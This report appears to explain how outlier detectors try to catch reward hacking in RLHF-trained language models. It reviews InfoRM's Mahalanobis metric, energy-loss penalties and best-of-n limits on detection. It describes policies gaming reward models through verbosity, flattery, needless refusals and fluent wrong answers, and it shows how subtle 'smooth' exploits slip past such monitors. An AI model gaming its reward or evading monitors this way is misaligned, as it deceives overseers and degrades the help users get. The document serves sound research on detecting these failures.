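# When outlier detection fails to catch reward hacking

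## Reward models, reward hacking and outlier detection

Reward hacking is a failure of machine learning in which a system earns a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes the standard example, in which an AI player in a boat-racing video game circled a small lagoon, hit the same targets repeatedly, and collected a high score while losing every race. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have a similar problem. Developers train them to write responses that score well under a second model, the reward model, which stands in for human judgement. The reward model is imperfect, so a response can score well because it is long, flattering or confident in tone.

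One proposed safeguard is an outlier detector, a statistical program that flags unusual data points. It should catch hacked responses if they look different from the responses the model gave before this training began, and nobody has to know in advance what the hack will be. Its weakness is that it measures how unusual a response is, which is different from how bad it is.

### How a language model learns from a reward model

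The usual procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the version that later work mostly follows. They started with GPT-3, an OpenAI model trained to continue internet text, and took it through three stages.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A team of about 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. This gives the rest of training a starting point, and people who build outlier detectors usually also use the SFT model's responses to define what is normal.

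Next comes the reward model. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, which yields up to 36 pairwise comparisons. A reward model $r$ takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns one number. The standard way to fit it is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

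$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

When the gap in scores is 0, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Fitting means choosing $r$ to make people's actual comparisons as probable as possible.

Reward models never match human preferences very closely. The contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training group 69.6% of the time. Some of the disagreement comes from differences in taste. Still, on ordinary responses, before any optimization, the score fails to match a given person's choice in about three of ten comparisons.

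Reinforcement learning then adjusts the SFT model so that its responses score higher. Researchers call the model in training the *policy* and write it $\pi(y \mid x)$, the probability that it gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. Training looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

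The second term penalizes drift from the SFT model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the natural logarithm of how many times more probable each response is under the policy than under the SFT model, and its unit is the nat. If a policy drops responses that made up half of the SFT model's probability and doubles the probability of each of the rest, the divergence is $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats. The constant $\beta$ sets how much reward is subtracted per nat. Ouyang and colleagues expected the policy to over-optimize the reward model and added the penalty to limit this.

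### Reward hacking, and two things called corruption

In this report, the *proxy reward* is the reward model's score, and the *true reward* is the quality that people wanted the score to measure. Reward hacking is raising the proxy reward without raising the true reward. An *exploit* is a particular way of doing this.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) give a more formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A pair of reward functions is hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone (proxy 1, true value 1) scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms (proxy 0, true value 2). If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, the pair is not hackable,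 but this depends on the robot having only a short list of possible policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies may randomize freely, the pair is always hackable unless the proxy is constant or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

So practically every reward model is hackable in this sense. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that we can't tell from hackability alone whether training will produce a good policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to practice. The proxy and true reward must correlate on the behavior of a base policy, and an optimized policy counts as hacking if it earns less true reward than the base policy did. For a language model, the natural base policy is the SFT model.

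The word "corruption" is confusing here because it has two uses. Everitt and colleagues use "reward corruption" for any situation where the observed reward differs from the true one. Examples include the boat race and a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. Much of the recent RLHF literature uses "corruption" more narrowly, for wrong labels among the human comparisons used to train the reward model. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, treat such labels as sparse outliers and prove that their method recovers the underlying reward as long as the number of bad labels grows more slowly than the dataset. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, consider an attacker who sees each honest label and can flip a limited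 number of them. In their guarantee, the damage from the attack grows in proportion to that number.

Bad labels are common and easy to miss. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF, a widely used public dataset, are noisy. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped some of the choices that 50 annotators had just made and asked them to justify the swapped choices; 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. Wu then trained reward models on partly swapped labels. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. With 50% swapped, the labels carried no information, and using the reward model to pick the best of up to 64 responses worked no better than picking at random. The model's scores for the chosen responses still rose as the number of candidates grew.

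A rising proxy and a flat true reward look just like reward hacking, and it would be natural to conclude that clean labels are the cure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran the experiment that rules this out. They let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the humans. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, always marking the response with the higher gold score as the better one, so that by construction no label was wrong. They fitted smaller proxy models to these labels and optimized policies against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on climbing. For reinforcement learning, with $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ as the distance travelled from the starting policy, the gold score fitted the curve

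$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta_{\mathrm{RL}} \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$ are fitted constants (the latter unrelated to the penalty's $\beta$). Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta_{\mathrm{RL}} - 1}$; beyond it, further training makes the responses worse. Adding a KL penalty amounted to stopping early on the same curve, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

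A policy can therefore exploit a reward model even if all of the model's training data was labeled honestly. This matters for outlier detection because bad labels affect a minority of comparisons in a fixed dataset, while exploitative responses come from the policy itself and could be nearly all of its output late in training.

### What an outlier detector consists of

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as a point that lies where the distribution of normal data has low probability. Building a detector from this definition requires choosing four things: a *reference sample* of responses that define normal, a *representation* that turns each response into a list of numbers, a *score* that measures how far a new response lies from the reference sample, and a *threshold* score above which the detector flags a response.

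In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) built a detector of this kind for reward hacking. It measures each response's Mahalanobis distance from a reference sample of SFT responses and flags those with a p-value below 0.01. The distance is computed on the internal representation of a reward model whose training discourages it from keeping information irrelevant to human preference. They report that hacked responses do lie far from the SFT responses.

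The Mahalanobis distance is distance from the centre of a sample, measured in units of the sample's own spread in each direction. For a response with representation $s$, and a reference sample with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$,

$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(s-\mu)}.$$

If the reference data follow a normal distribution in $p$ dimensions, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $p$ degrees of freedom, and the threshold can be taken from that distribution. *Distribution of Variables by Method of Outlier Detection* describes this as the most commonly recommended test for outliers in several variables. It also notes that outliers in the reference sample distort the covariance matrix and therefore the distance.

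Take a made-up case with two features, the length of a response and the number of factual claims in it. Reference responses average 200 words with a standard deviation of 50, and 10 claims with a standard deviation of 3. Longer responses contain more claims, with a correlation of 0.8. In two dimensions the chance that $D^2$ exceeds $t$ is $e^{-t/2}$, so a threshold that flags 1% of normal responses sits at $D^2 = -2\ln 0.01 \approx 9.21$. Now compare two responses of 300 words each. The one with 16 claims lies two standard deviations above average on both features. The one with 4 claims lies two above on length and two below on claims. Writing $z_1$ and $z_2$ for these standardized values,

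$$D^2 = \frac{z_1^2 - 2(0.8)z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1-0.8^2},$$

which gives 4.4 for the response with 16 claims and 40 for the response with 4. The detector passes the dense response and flags the padded one, although neither is extreme on any single feature. Direction matters a great deal here. If length and claims grow in step, a response can reach about 344 words before it crosses the threshold. If claims fall as length grows, at the same rate in standard deviations, the limit is about 248.

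Two rates describe how well a detector performs at a given threshold. The *false-positive rate* is the share of normal responses it flags, and the *detection rate* is the share of exploits it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes this trade-off across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen exploit gets a higher outlier score than a randomly chosen normal response, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

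When exploits are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if it has a high detection rate and a low false-positive rate. If 100 of 10,000 responses are exploits, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate flags 90 exploits and 99 normal responses.

A detector's AUROC also depends on the anomalies it is tested on, so a high score on one set may not carry over to another. Ohemeng and Sheldon (2026), in *Chi-Squared Detection of Physical Accident Signatures in Nuclear Power Plant Data*, tested a Mahalanobis detector on 96 simulated plant measurements. It flagged 96.6% of samples from 17 kinds of accident at a false-positive rate of 0.98%, with an AUROC of 0.9989. They then made the sensor readings drift by half a standard deviation, as a careful saboteur might. The same detector flagged 1.5% of those samples, close to its false-positive rate.

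### Rarity and value

An outlier score measures how rare an output is relative to a reference sample. Reward hacking exploits a gap between what the reward model rewards and what people wanted. When should we expect outputs that exploit this gap to be rare in the reference sample?

There is a decent argument that reward-hacked responses will often be outliers. Most of the comparisons used to train a reward model come from SFT-like responses, as they did for Ouyang and colleagues, and the reward model has to extrapolate to responses unlike these. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that strong optimization pushes the policy into these thinly covered regions, where the proxy breaks down. Distance from the SFT sample would be a fair warning sign of hacking there, but a reward model that errs on ordinary comparisons can also be exploited with responses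 close to the sample. A policy can raise its score by giving more of the long or agreeable responses that the SFT model gave occasionally, and no single response need look unusual.

All four combinations of rarity and value occur:

| | Bad | Good |
|---|---|---|
| **Rare** | A page that repeats one high-scoring phrase | A correct answer in a language almost absent from the reference sample |
| **Common** | A fluent, confident, wrong answer | A plain correct answer to a plain question |

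Outlier detection can catch exploits that produce rare responses, but in language models the responses that exploit the reward model may be common. Wang and colleagues describe the amplification of surface features, such as wordiness and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them), as the most common form of reward hacking. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a preference for fluent wrong answers among the usual errors in human comparison data, so the reward model may well have learned to score such answers highly. A *smooth exploit* is one whose individual responses all fall within the range that a given detector accepts. A detector that uses a different representation of the responses might still expose it.

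Outlier detection can also flag responses that are rare but good. Ruff and colleagues mention cancer patients who survive for a very long time, anomalies that medical researchers would least like to discard. InstructGPT, the model that Ouyang and colleagues trained, sometimes followed instructions in other languages even though its training data were over 96% English. A detector built on that data could easily flag a helpful answer in Swahili. The chi-squared threshold doesn't protect such answers, because it fixes the false-positive rate only for responses that resemble the reference sample. Reinforcement learning is meant to produce responses that are better than those, and presumably somewhat different from them.

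Moving the threshold doesn't help when good and bad responses have the same feature values. Suppose all 16 claims in the dense 300-word response above are false. Its $D^2$ is still 4.4, because neither feature measures truth. A threshold low enough to catch it would flag about 11% of normal responses, along with every 300-word response with 16 true claims.

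## The evidence that hacked responses are outliers

The best evidence for outlier detection comes from three papers led by Yuchun Miao of Wuhan University. The detector described above, which flags responses at a large Mahalanobis distance from an SFT sample, comes from the latest and most thorough of them. In that paper's example of the kind of response it catches, a user asks whether there are any weird Christmas traditions. The policy describes the Krampus, a horned demon who punishes naughty children, moves on to Christmas dinner and gingerbread houses, and then repeatedly wishes the user a wonderful holiday season and offers further help. A response like this should stand out, but whether the result extends to subtler exploits depends on how the detector represents responses and on who decided which ones were hacked.

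### A reward model with a bottleneck

Miao and colleagues trace much of reward hacking to reward models that learn the wrong features. For example, people often prefer detailed answers, which tend to be long, so a reward model can fit the comparisons fairly well by scoring length. Their reward model, InfoRM, limits how much information about a response can affect the score. An encoder (a language model with an extra output layer) takes a prompt and response, together written $x$, and outputs the means and standard deviations of 128 or 256 normal distributions. Randomly drawing one number from each distribution gives a list $s$, which a small network $g$ turns into a reward.

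In its ideal form, training chooses the encoder and the network to maximize

$$I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S\mid Y),$$

where $X$ stands for the text, $S$ for its representation and $Y$ for the human choice between two responses. $I$ is mutual information, the amount (in nats) that one quantity reveals about another. The first term favors representations that predict the human choice. The second charges for everything else that the representation retains about the text, at a price set by $\beta$. This is the information bottleneck.

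Mutual information is very hard to compute for text, so the training procedure maximizes a lower bound instead:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(g(s_w)-g(s_l)\big)\;-\;\beta\sum_{x\in\{x_w,\,x_l\}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(S\mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)\Big].$$

The first part is the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. The second part penalizes the encoder when the distribution it produces for a response differs from a standard normal, which is the same target for every response. An encoder that always produced the standard normal would avoid this penalty, but its output would carry no information about the response.

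If a single number in $s$ has a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation 1, its KL divergence from the standard normal is $m^2/2$ nats. Suppose the encoder marks a long response with a mean of 2 and a short one with a mean of 0. The divergence for the long response is 2 nats, which becomes a penalty of 0.2 after multiplying by $\beta = 0.1$, the value that worked best in the experiments. To offset this penalty, the mark has to raise the predicted probability of the human's actual choice from, say, 60% to 73%. Features that improve predictions too little to offset their penalty should disappear from $s$. Length could still survive if it predicts choices well enough, because the objective rewards predictive features even when they merely accompany what people value.

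In practice the bottleneck seems to help. Policies trained against InfoRM wrote much shorter responses than policies trained against a standard reward model. On RewardBench, a test of reward models on unfamiliar comparisons, InfoRM beat the standard model by 1.2 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on the underlying language model. On comparisons like those in the training data, the two were about equally accurate. As a side effect, the bottleneck pulls all representations toward one compact, roughly normal cloud, which is convenient for outlier detection because a chi-squared test assumes that shape.

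### From distance to alarm

The detector encodes a sample of SFT responses with InfoRM, takes their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and computes the squared Mahalanobis distance $D_i^2$ of each response $i$ from the policy in training. The chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom for each of the $d$ numbers in $s$, then gives a p-value, the probability that a normal response would lie at least as far out:

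$$p_i = 1 - F_{\chi^2_d}\big(D_i^2\big).$$

Miao and colleagues measure how severe the hacking is with the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP), the share of the policy's responses that the detector flags at $p_i < 0.01$. If the assumptions hold, a policy identical to the SFT model would have a MOP of about 1%, so only the excess over 1% is a warning sign.

With 128 dimensions, the average normal response has a $D^2$ of 128, and the threshold is about 168. The detector would flag a response that is ordinary in 127 dimensions only if it were about 6.4 standard deviations from the mean in the remaining one. So the flagged responses must be either very far from the mean in a few dimensions or moderately far in many.

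MOP replaced an earlier measure, the Cluster Separation Index (CSI), which Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, built on the same kind of representation. The CSI sorts the policy's responses into clusters $C_1,\dots,C_n$, finds the distance $d_i$ from the centre of each cluster to the nearest SFT response, and adds these distances up, weighted by cluster size:

$$\mathrm{CSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} |C_i|\, d_i.$$

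Suppose 1,000 responses form one cluster at a distance of 0.5, which gives a CSI of 500. If 100 of them move to a distance of 20 and the rest don't move, the CSI rises to 2,450. In a training run against a standard reward model, the CSI jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high, just as outliers appeared in the plots. But the CSI has no natural scale, since it doubles when the number of responses doubles, and no particular value indicates hacking. Miao and colleagues also acknowledged that it lagged somewhat and required running the policy on test prompts. MOP solves the scale problem because it is a share of responses and has a nominal error rate.

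### What the experiments found

Miao and colleagues ran their tests on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They fine-tuned each on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and trained reward models on two sets of human comparisons from Anthropic, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. They then optimized the fine-tuned models with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and collected responses to prompts from fifteen datasets, from trivia to unsafe requests.

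No gold reward model was available to identify hacked responses, so GPT-4 labeled them. Its instructions listed three signs of hacking: heavy repetition, refusing an ordinary request out of excessive caution, and straying far from the question. Across all four models and fifteen datasets, the responses that GPT-4 labeled as hacked were far from the SFT responses in InfoRM's representation, while the policy's other responses stayed close to them.

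The closeness of those other responses matters because the detector could have flagged improvement along with hacking. In these experiments, it mostly did not flag improvement. However, the evidence for the separation consists of scatter plots and histograms, with no detection rate or AUROC, so it is unclear how many hacked responses the detector misses at the 1% threshold.

MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply for policies trained against a standard reward model. It stayed much lower for policies trained against InfoRM. At intervals during training, GPT-4 also compared the policy's responses with the SFT model's and judged which people would prefer. Policies trained against the standard reward model did markedly worse in the later stages. GPT-4's instructions didn't mention repetition, caution or digression, so the result is a partly independent sign that something had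 gone wrong.

With Llama2-7B, using MOP to decide when to stop training against the standard reward model produced a policy with a higher win rate than either training to the end or adding a KL penalty. This is probably the strongest evidence in the paper, because it tests whether MOP is useful and not just whether it agrees with a label. MOP was less useful for setting $\beta$. It rose late in training when $\beta$ was below 0.1, which fits with the win rate peaking at 0.1. But MOP was also low at larger values, so it couldn't be used to tell when the bottleneck had started to discard useful information.

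The choice of distance mattered a lot. On Llama2-7B's responses to AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, hacked responses formed their own cluster under Mahalanobis distance. With Euclidean distance, they overlapped heavily with normal responses, and with cosine distance, nearly all distances were close to zero. This is probably because Mahalanobis distance gives extra weight to directions in which SFT responses hardly vary. If SFT responses have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 0.5 in another, a shift of 5 in the narrow direction is unremarkable in Euclidean distance but equals ten standard deviations. The hacked responses apparently differed from SFT responses in such narrow directions.

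An appendix on MOP's reliability repeats the training curves on all fifteen datasets, but only for Llama2-7B. MOP rose when outliers appeared in plots of InfoRM's representation. This is good evidence that MOP counts outliers correctly, but it adds little evidence that the outliers are hacked responses, because the plots and the metric come from the same representation.

### How far the finding reaches

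Hacked responses are not outliers in every representation. In the standard reward model's internal representation, responses were more spread out, and outliers didn't reliably correspond to hacking. Miao and colleagues had already found only a weak correlation between the two in that representation in 2024. The result therefore applies to responses as InfoRM encodes them, and developers can't assume it will carry over to their own reward model. They can still use InfoRM purely as a monitor. The starkest outliers came from policies trained against a standard reward model, with InfoRM used only for monitoring.

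The dependence on InfoRM is more troubling when InfoRM also supplies the reward. The reward and the outlier distance both depend only on $s$, so two responses with the same $s$ get the same reward and the same distance. The bottleneck also removes information that doesn't help predict people's choices. If annotators can't tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, correctness doesn't help predict their choices, and the encoder isn't trained to keep it. The wrong answer can then get the same high reward and short distance as the correct one. Wang and colleagues describe the reward part of this problem, noting that a flawed evaluator can give a valid proof and a fabricated argument exactly the same score.

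GPT-4's labels also limit the finding, because an exploit that GPT-4 doesn't recognize counts as a normal response. If the policies had learned to give confident wrong answers that resembled SFT responses, those answers would appear among the normal points in the plots, and the separation would look just as clean. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, checked labels of this kind against human judgement. Two expert annotators examined 200 responses to AlpacaFarm prompts and agreed with GPT-4 on 97.5% of them. But the annotators used the same descriptions of hacking as GPT-4, so their agreement shows that GPT-4 applies the criteria much as people do, not that the criteria cover the exploits that matter. Wang and colleagues compare the general difficulty to unknown vulnerabilities in computer security, since a detector that does well on known hacks may miss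 new ones.

None of this casts much doubt on the narrower claim. Repetitive, overcautious and rambling responses are real failures that arose in all four models, and InfoRM's representation separated them from other responses without being trained on examples of hacking.

According to a footnote in the paper, the authors make the data approximately normal by discarding samples outside a high-probability ellipsoid. The chi-squared test therefore describes only the SFT responses that remain. Ordinary responses from the discarded tail may be flagged as outliers, so a threshold of 0.01 no longer guarantees a 1% false-positive rate. Even so, hacked responses can still be much farther from the SFT data than normal ones, and a rise in MOP during a training run still means that more responses have crossed the same threshold.

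The other footnote mentions a "locality-preserving mapping", applied to the representations before computing the distances, which makes hacked responses "more distinguishable as outliers". The paper doesn't specify the mapping. A fixed mapping can't separate responses with identical representations, so InfoRM must already encode some difference between hacked and normal responses, but the mapping can magnify a small difference. If the authors chose it because it separated the hacks they knew about, the separation they report on those hacks is optimistic, and plain Mahalanobis distances on InfoRM's output might give a weaker detector.

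### Distance as a penalty

If hacked responses lie far from the SFT sample, the obvious next step is to discourage the policy from going there. Miao and colleagues do this with a penalty they call IBL, for information bottleneck latent regularization. The policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x) - \gamma\, D(x)\big],$$

where $D(x)$ is the Mahalanobis distance in InfoRM's representation and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. They call this a "distribution-level" constraint, in contrast to the KL penalty on the probabilities of individual tokens, but the penalty still applies to one response at a time.

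They also offer a theoretical reason why it should work. Suppose the reward is linear in the representation, $r(x) = \theta^\top h(x)$, and the human comparisons narrow the unknown weights $\theta$ down to an ellipsoid around an estimate $\hat\theta$:

$$(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top\,\Sigma\,(\theta-\hat\theta) \le B.$$

A cautious policy would maximize the lowest reward that any weights in this ellipsoid allow. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that lowest reward is

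$$\hat\theta^\top h(x) - \sqrt{B}\,\sqrt{h(x)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,h(x)}.$$

The second term becomes the IBL penalty if $h(x)$ is measured from the SFT mean. The intuition is that if SFT responses hardly vary in some direction, comparisons between them reveal little about how much reward that direction deserves. The estimated weight could be badly wrong, which makes the predicted reward unreliable when a policy moves far in that direction. This would also explain why the Mahalanobis distance separated hacked responses and the Euclidean distance did not.

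The proof is an idealization. InfoRM computes its reward with a nonlinear network, and the proof assumes that the compared responses come from the SFT model's distribution, whereas in these experiments the comparisons came from Anthropic and the SFT models learned from ShareGPT. A deeper limitation is that, even if every assumption held, the penalty would guard against guesses about unfamiliar responses but do little about mistakes that annotators make on familiar ones. This is because the ellipsoid represents uncertainty about the weights that best explain the annotators' choices. If annotators consistently like flattery, those weights reward flattery, and more data only makes the estimate more certain.

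The measured benefits fit this account fairly well. On harmlessness prompts, where policies trained against InfoRM still showed some hacking, adding IBL won 35–44% of GPT-4's comparisons with plain InfoRM and lost 16–20%, depending on the model. On helpfulness prompts, where little hacking remained, it won 26–32% and lost 19–28%. The advantage over a KL penalty was larger there, with InfoRM plus IBL winning 51–62% of comparisons with InfoRM plus a KL penalty and losing 13–17%. So the distance penalty seems to leave the policy more room to improve. The low MOP of these policies is weaker evidence than their win rates, since training had reduced the distance that MOP measures.

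### Energy loss inside the policy

InfoRM's distance comes from a reward model. Miao and colleagues found another sign of hacking inside the policy itself. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers, the hidden state, and passes on a new one. The "energy" of a hidden state is the sum of the absolute values of its numbers, written $\|h\|_1$. The energy loss of a layer is

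$$\Delta E(x) = \|h^{\mathrm{in}}(x)\|_1 - \|h^{\mathrm{out}}(x)\|_1,$$

averaged over the tokens (words or parts of words) of the response. The term has nothing to do with electricity or heat.

They tracked energy loss in the final layer of Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, on both general dialogue and summarization. It rose gradually during reinforcement learning in every case. Responses from the trained policies generally had higher energy loss than SFT responses, and hacked responses had even higher energy loss. Earlier layers showed similar trends, but less consistently.

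As with MOP, the authors turned the signal into a penalty. Their algorithm, EPPO, subtracts from the reward a multiple of

$$\big|\Delta E^{\mathrm{SFT}}(x) - \Delta E^{\mathrm{RLHF}}(x)\big|,$$

the difference between the SFT model's energy loss and the policy's on the same prompt. This is a different kind of reference sample from InfoRM's. InfoRM compares a response with a pool of SFT responses to many prompts, while EPPO has a separate baseline for each prompt, so an unusual question doesn't by itself make an answer look suspicious.

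On Llama3-8B, with GPT-4 as judge, EPPO won 68% of AlpacaFarm comparisons against unpenalized PPO and lost 12%. Against PPO with a KL penalty, it won 51% and lost 20%. Human judges gave similar results for the KL comparison, with EPPO winning 49% and losing 19%. EPPO also beat a length penalty, which left some hacking in place because it doesn't address excessive caution. This supports using general anomaly signals over checks for one known exploit.

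The theory behind energy loss is weaker than these results. Miao and colleagues prove an upper bound on the mutual information between prompt $X$ and response $Y$, which they take as a measure of how relevant the response is:

$$I(X;Y) \le \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta E(X)+\alpha)^2\big] + \log\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}, \qquad \alpha = \mathbb{E}\|H^{\mathrm{out}}\|_1 - \mathbb{E}\|H^{\mathrm{in}}\|_1.$$

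They conclude that rising energy loss lowers the bound while energy loss is below $-\alpha$, and they acknowledge that its effect above this threshold is an open question. But $-\alpha$ is defined as the average energy loss, and hacked responses have unusually high energy loss, so they would normally fall above the threshold, where the theorem doesn't help. Adding the same amount to every response's energy loss would not change the bound. A second theorem bounds relevance by the size of the output state. Most of the rise in energy loss comes from that state shrinking, which does lower this second bound, but lowering the bound doesn't prove that relevance has fallen.

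The direct measurements are more convincing. To measure how much a response depends on its prompt, the authors compared its perplexity (roughly, how surprising a language model finds the text) with and without the prompt. If adding the prompt cuts perplexity from 20 to 8, the dependence is $(20-8)/20 = 0.6$. A stock paragraph of good wishes might drop only from 10 to 9, a dependence of 0.1. In the three models they plotted, responses with excessive energy loss depended less on their prompts.

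On dialogue, the hacking labels used to test this second signal again came from GPT-4 and a similar list of criteria. On summarization, GPT-4 couldn't identify hacked summaries precisely enough, so InfoRM's outliers were used as the labels. Two annotators agreed with those labels on 95% of 200 cases, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many summaries were hacked. If 5% were, a detector that never flagged anything would also score 95%. The summarization results therefore show mainly that two anomaly signals agree with each other. Stronger evidence comes from policies trained with EPPO against a standard reward model, which produced far fewer outliers in InfoRM's representation even though their training never penalized distance in that representation. Energy loss and InfoRM's distance therefore seem to respond to some of the same failures.

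A needless refusal, a digression or a paragraph of repeated good wishes could follow many different prompts, so a signal that tracks dependence on the prompt has a good chance of catching them. But to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, a policy has to use what the user wrote, so a flattering response may depend on the prompt as strongly as an honest one would. The energy-loss results give no reason to expect flattery to stand out.

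## How much trace an exploit has to leave

The repetitive and rambling responses that Miao and colleagues caught were easy to tell apart from SFT responses, but an exploit earns the same reward whether or not it looks strange. We can calculate in advance an upper limit on how many of the policy's responses a detector can flag. A policy that has moved only a little from the SFT model gives mostly the same responses at slightly different rates, so a detector that accepts nearly all SFT responses has to accept most of the policy's responses too.

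### Picking the best of n responses

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model needs no training. In best-of-n sampling, which Wu used to test reward models trained on swapped labels, the SFT model writes $n$ responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derived the exact probability of each outcome, assuming that no two responses have the same score. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a random SFT response scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. The winner is $y$ when all $n$ candidates score no higher than $y$ and at least one of them is $y$ itself, so

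$$\pi^{(n)}(y\mid x) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n.$$

The difference $F(y)-F^-(y)$ is just $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)$. Since $a^n-b^n=(a-b)(a^{n-1}+a^{n-2}b+\dots+b^{n-1})$, and each of the $n$ terms in the last bracket is at most 1,

$$\pi^{(n)}(y\mid x) \le n\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x).$$

Best-of-$n$ sampling makes no response, and no set of responses, more than $n$ times as likely. This includes the set that a detector flags, so a detector with a 1% false-positive rate flags at most 4% of the selected responses at $n=4$ and 16% at $n=16$. The winner can be flagged only if at least one candidate is, which gives a slightly tighter bound of $1-0.99^n$, or 3.9% and 14.9%.

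| $n$ | Most responses a 1% detector can flag | KL divergence, at most | Chance of outscoring a fresh SFT response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.64 nats | 80% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 1.8 nats | 94% |
| 64 | 47% | 3.2 nats | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 3.6 nats | 99% |

The last column follows from symmetry, because the best of $n+1$ responses is among the first $n$ with probability $n/(n+1)$. So choosing the best of four changes the proxy reward a lot while leaving little for a detector to find. The KL column uses the formula $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which Beirami and colleagues showed is only an upper bound, although many papers had treated it as exact. For instance, if the SFT model has just two equally likely responses, the divergence cannot exceed $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats, however large $n$ is.

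These limits apply to any detector that judges one response at a time, even if its designer knows exactly what the exploit looks like. They assume that the detector flags 1% of SFT responses to the same prompts. If it actually flags 3%, as could happen when developers trim the reference sample, the limit at $n=4$ rises to about 12%.

The simple bound is uninformative once $n$ times the false-positive rate reaches 100%, which happens at $n=100$ for a detector with a 1% false-positive rate. The tighter bound stays below 100%, but it passes 95% at about $n=300$ and is almost uninformative by then. Below these values, actual detectors will usually flag much less than the bound allows. They reach the bound only if the flagged responses are the ones that the reward model scores highest. If flagged responses score about the same as others, the flagged share stays at 1% for every $n$. If they are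 mostly bad answers with low scores, the flagged share falls as selection gets stronger, so the detector raises fewer alarms while the policy exploits the reward model more.

When only some of the winning responses are exploits, the detector can catch a larger fraction of them. Suppose a quarter of the winning responses at $n=4$ are exploits. The detector flags at most 4% of winning responses, so even if every flagged response were an exploit, it would catch at most 16% of the exploits. If exploits make up 4% of winning responses or less, the bound allows the detector to catch all of them. In general, with a false-positive rate $\alpha$ and a share $q$ of exploits, the detection rate is at most $n\alpha/q$.

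The bound also implies a minimum frequency for an exploit in the reference sample. If an exploit accounts for half of the winning responses at $n=16$, it must have accounted for at least 4% of the SFT model's responses, so the sample that defines "normal" for the detector already includes it.

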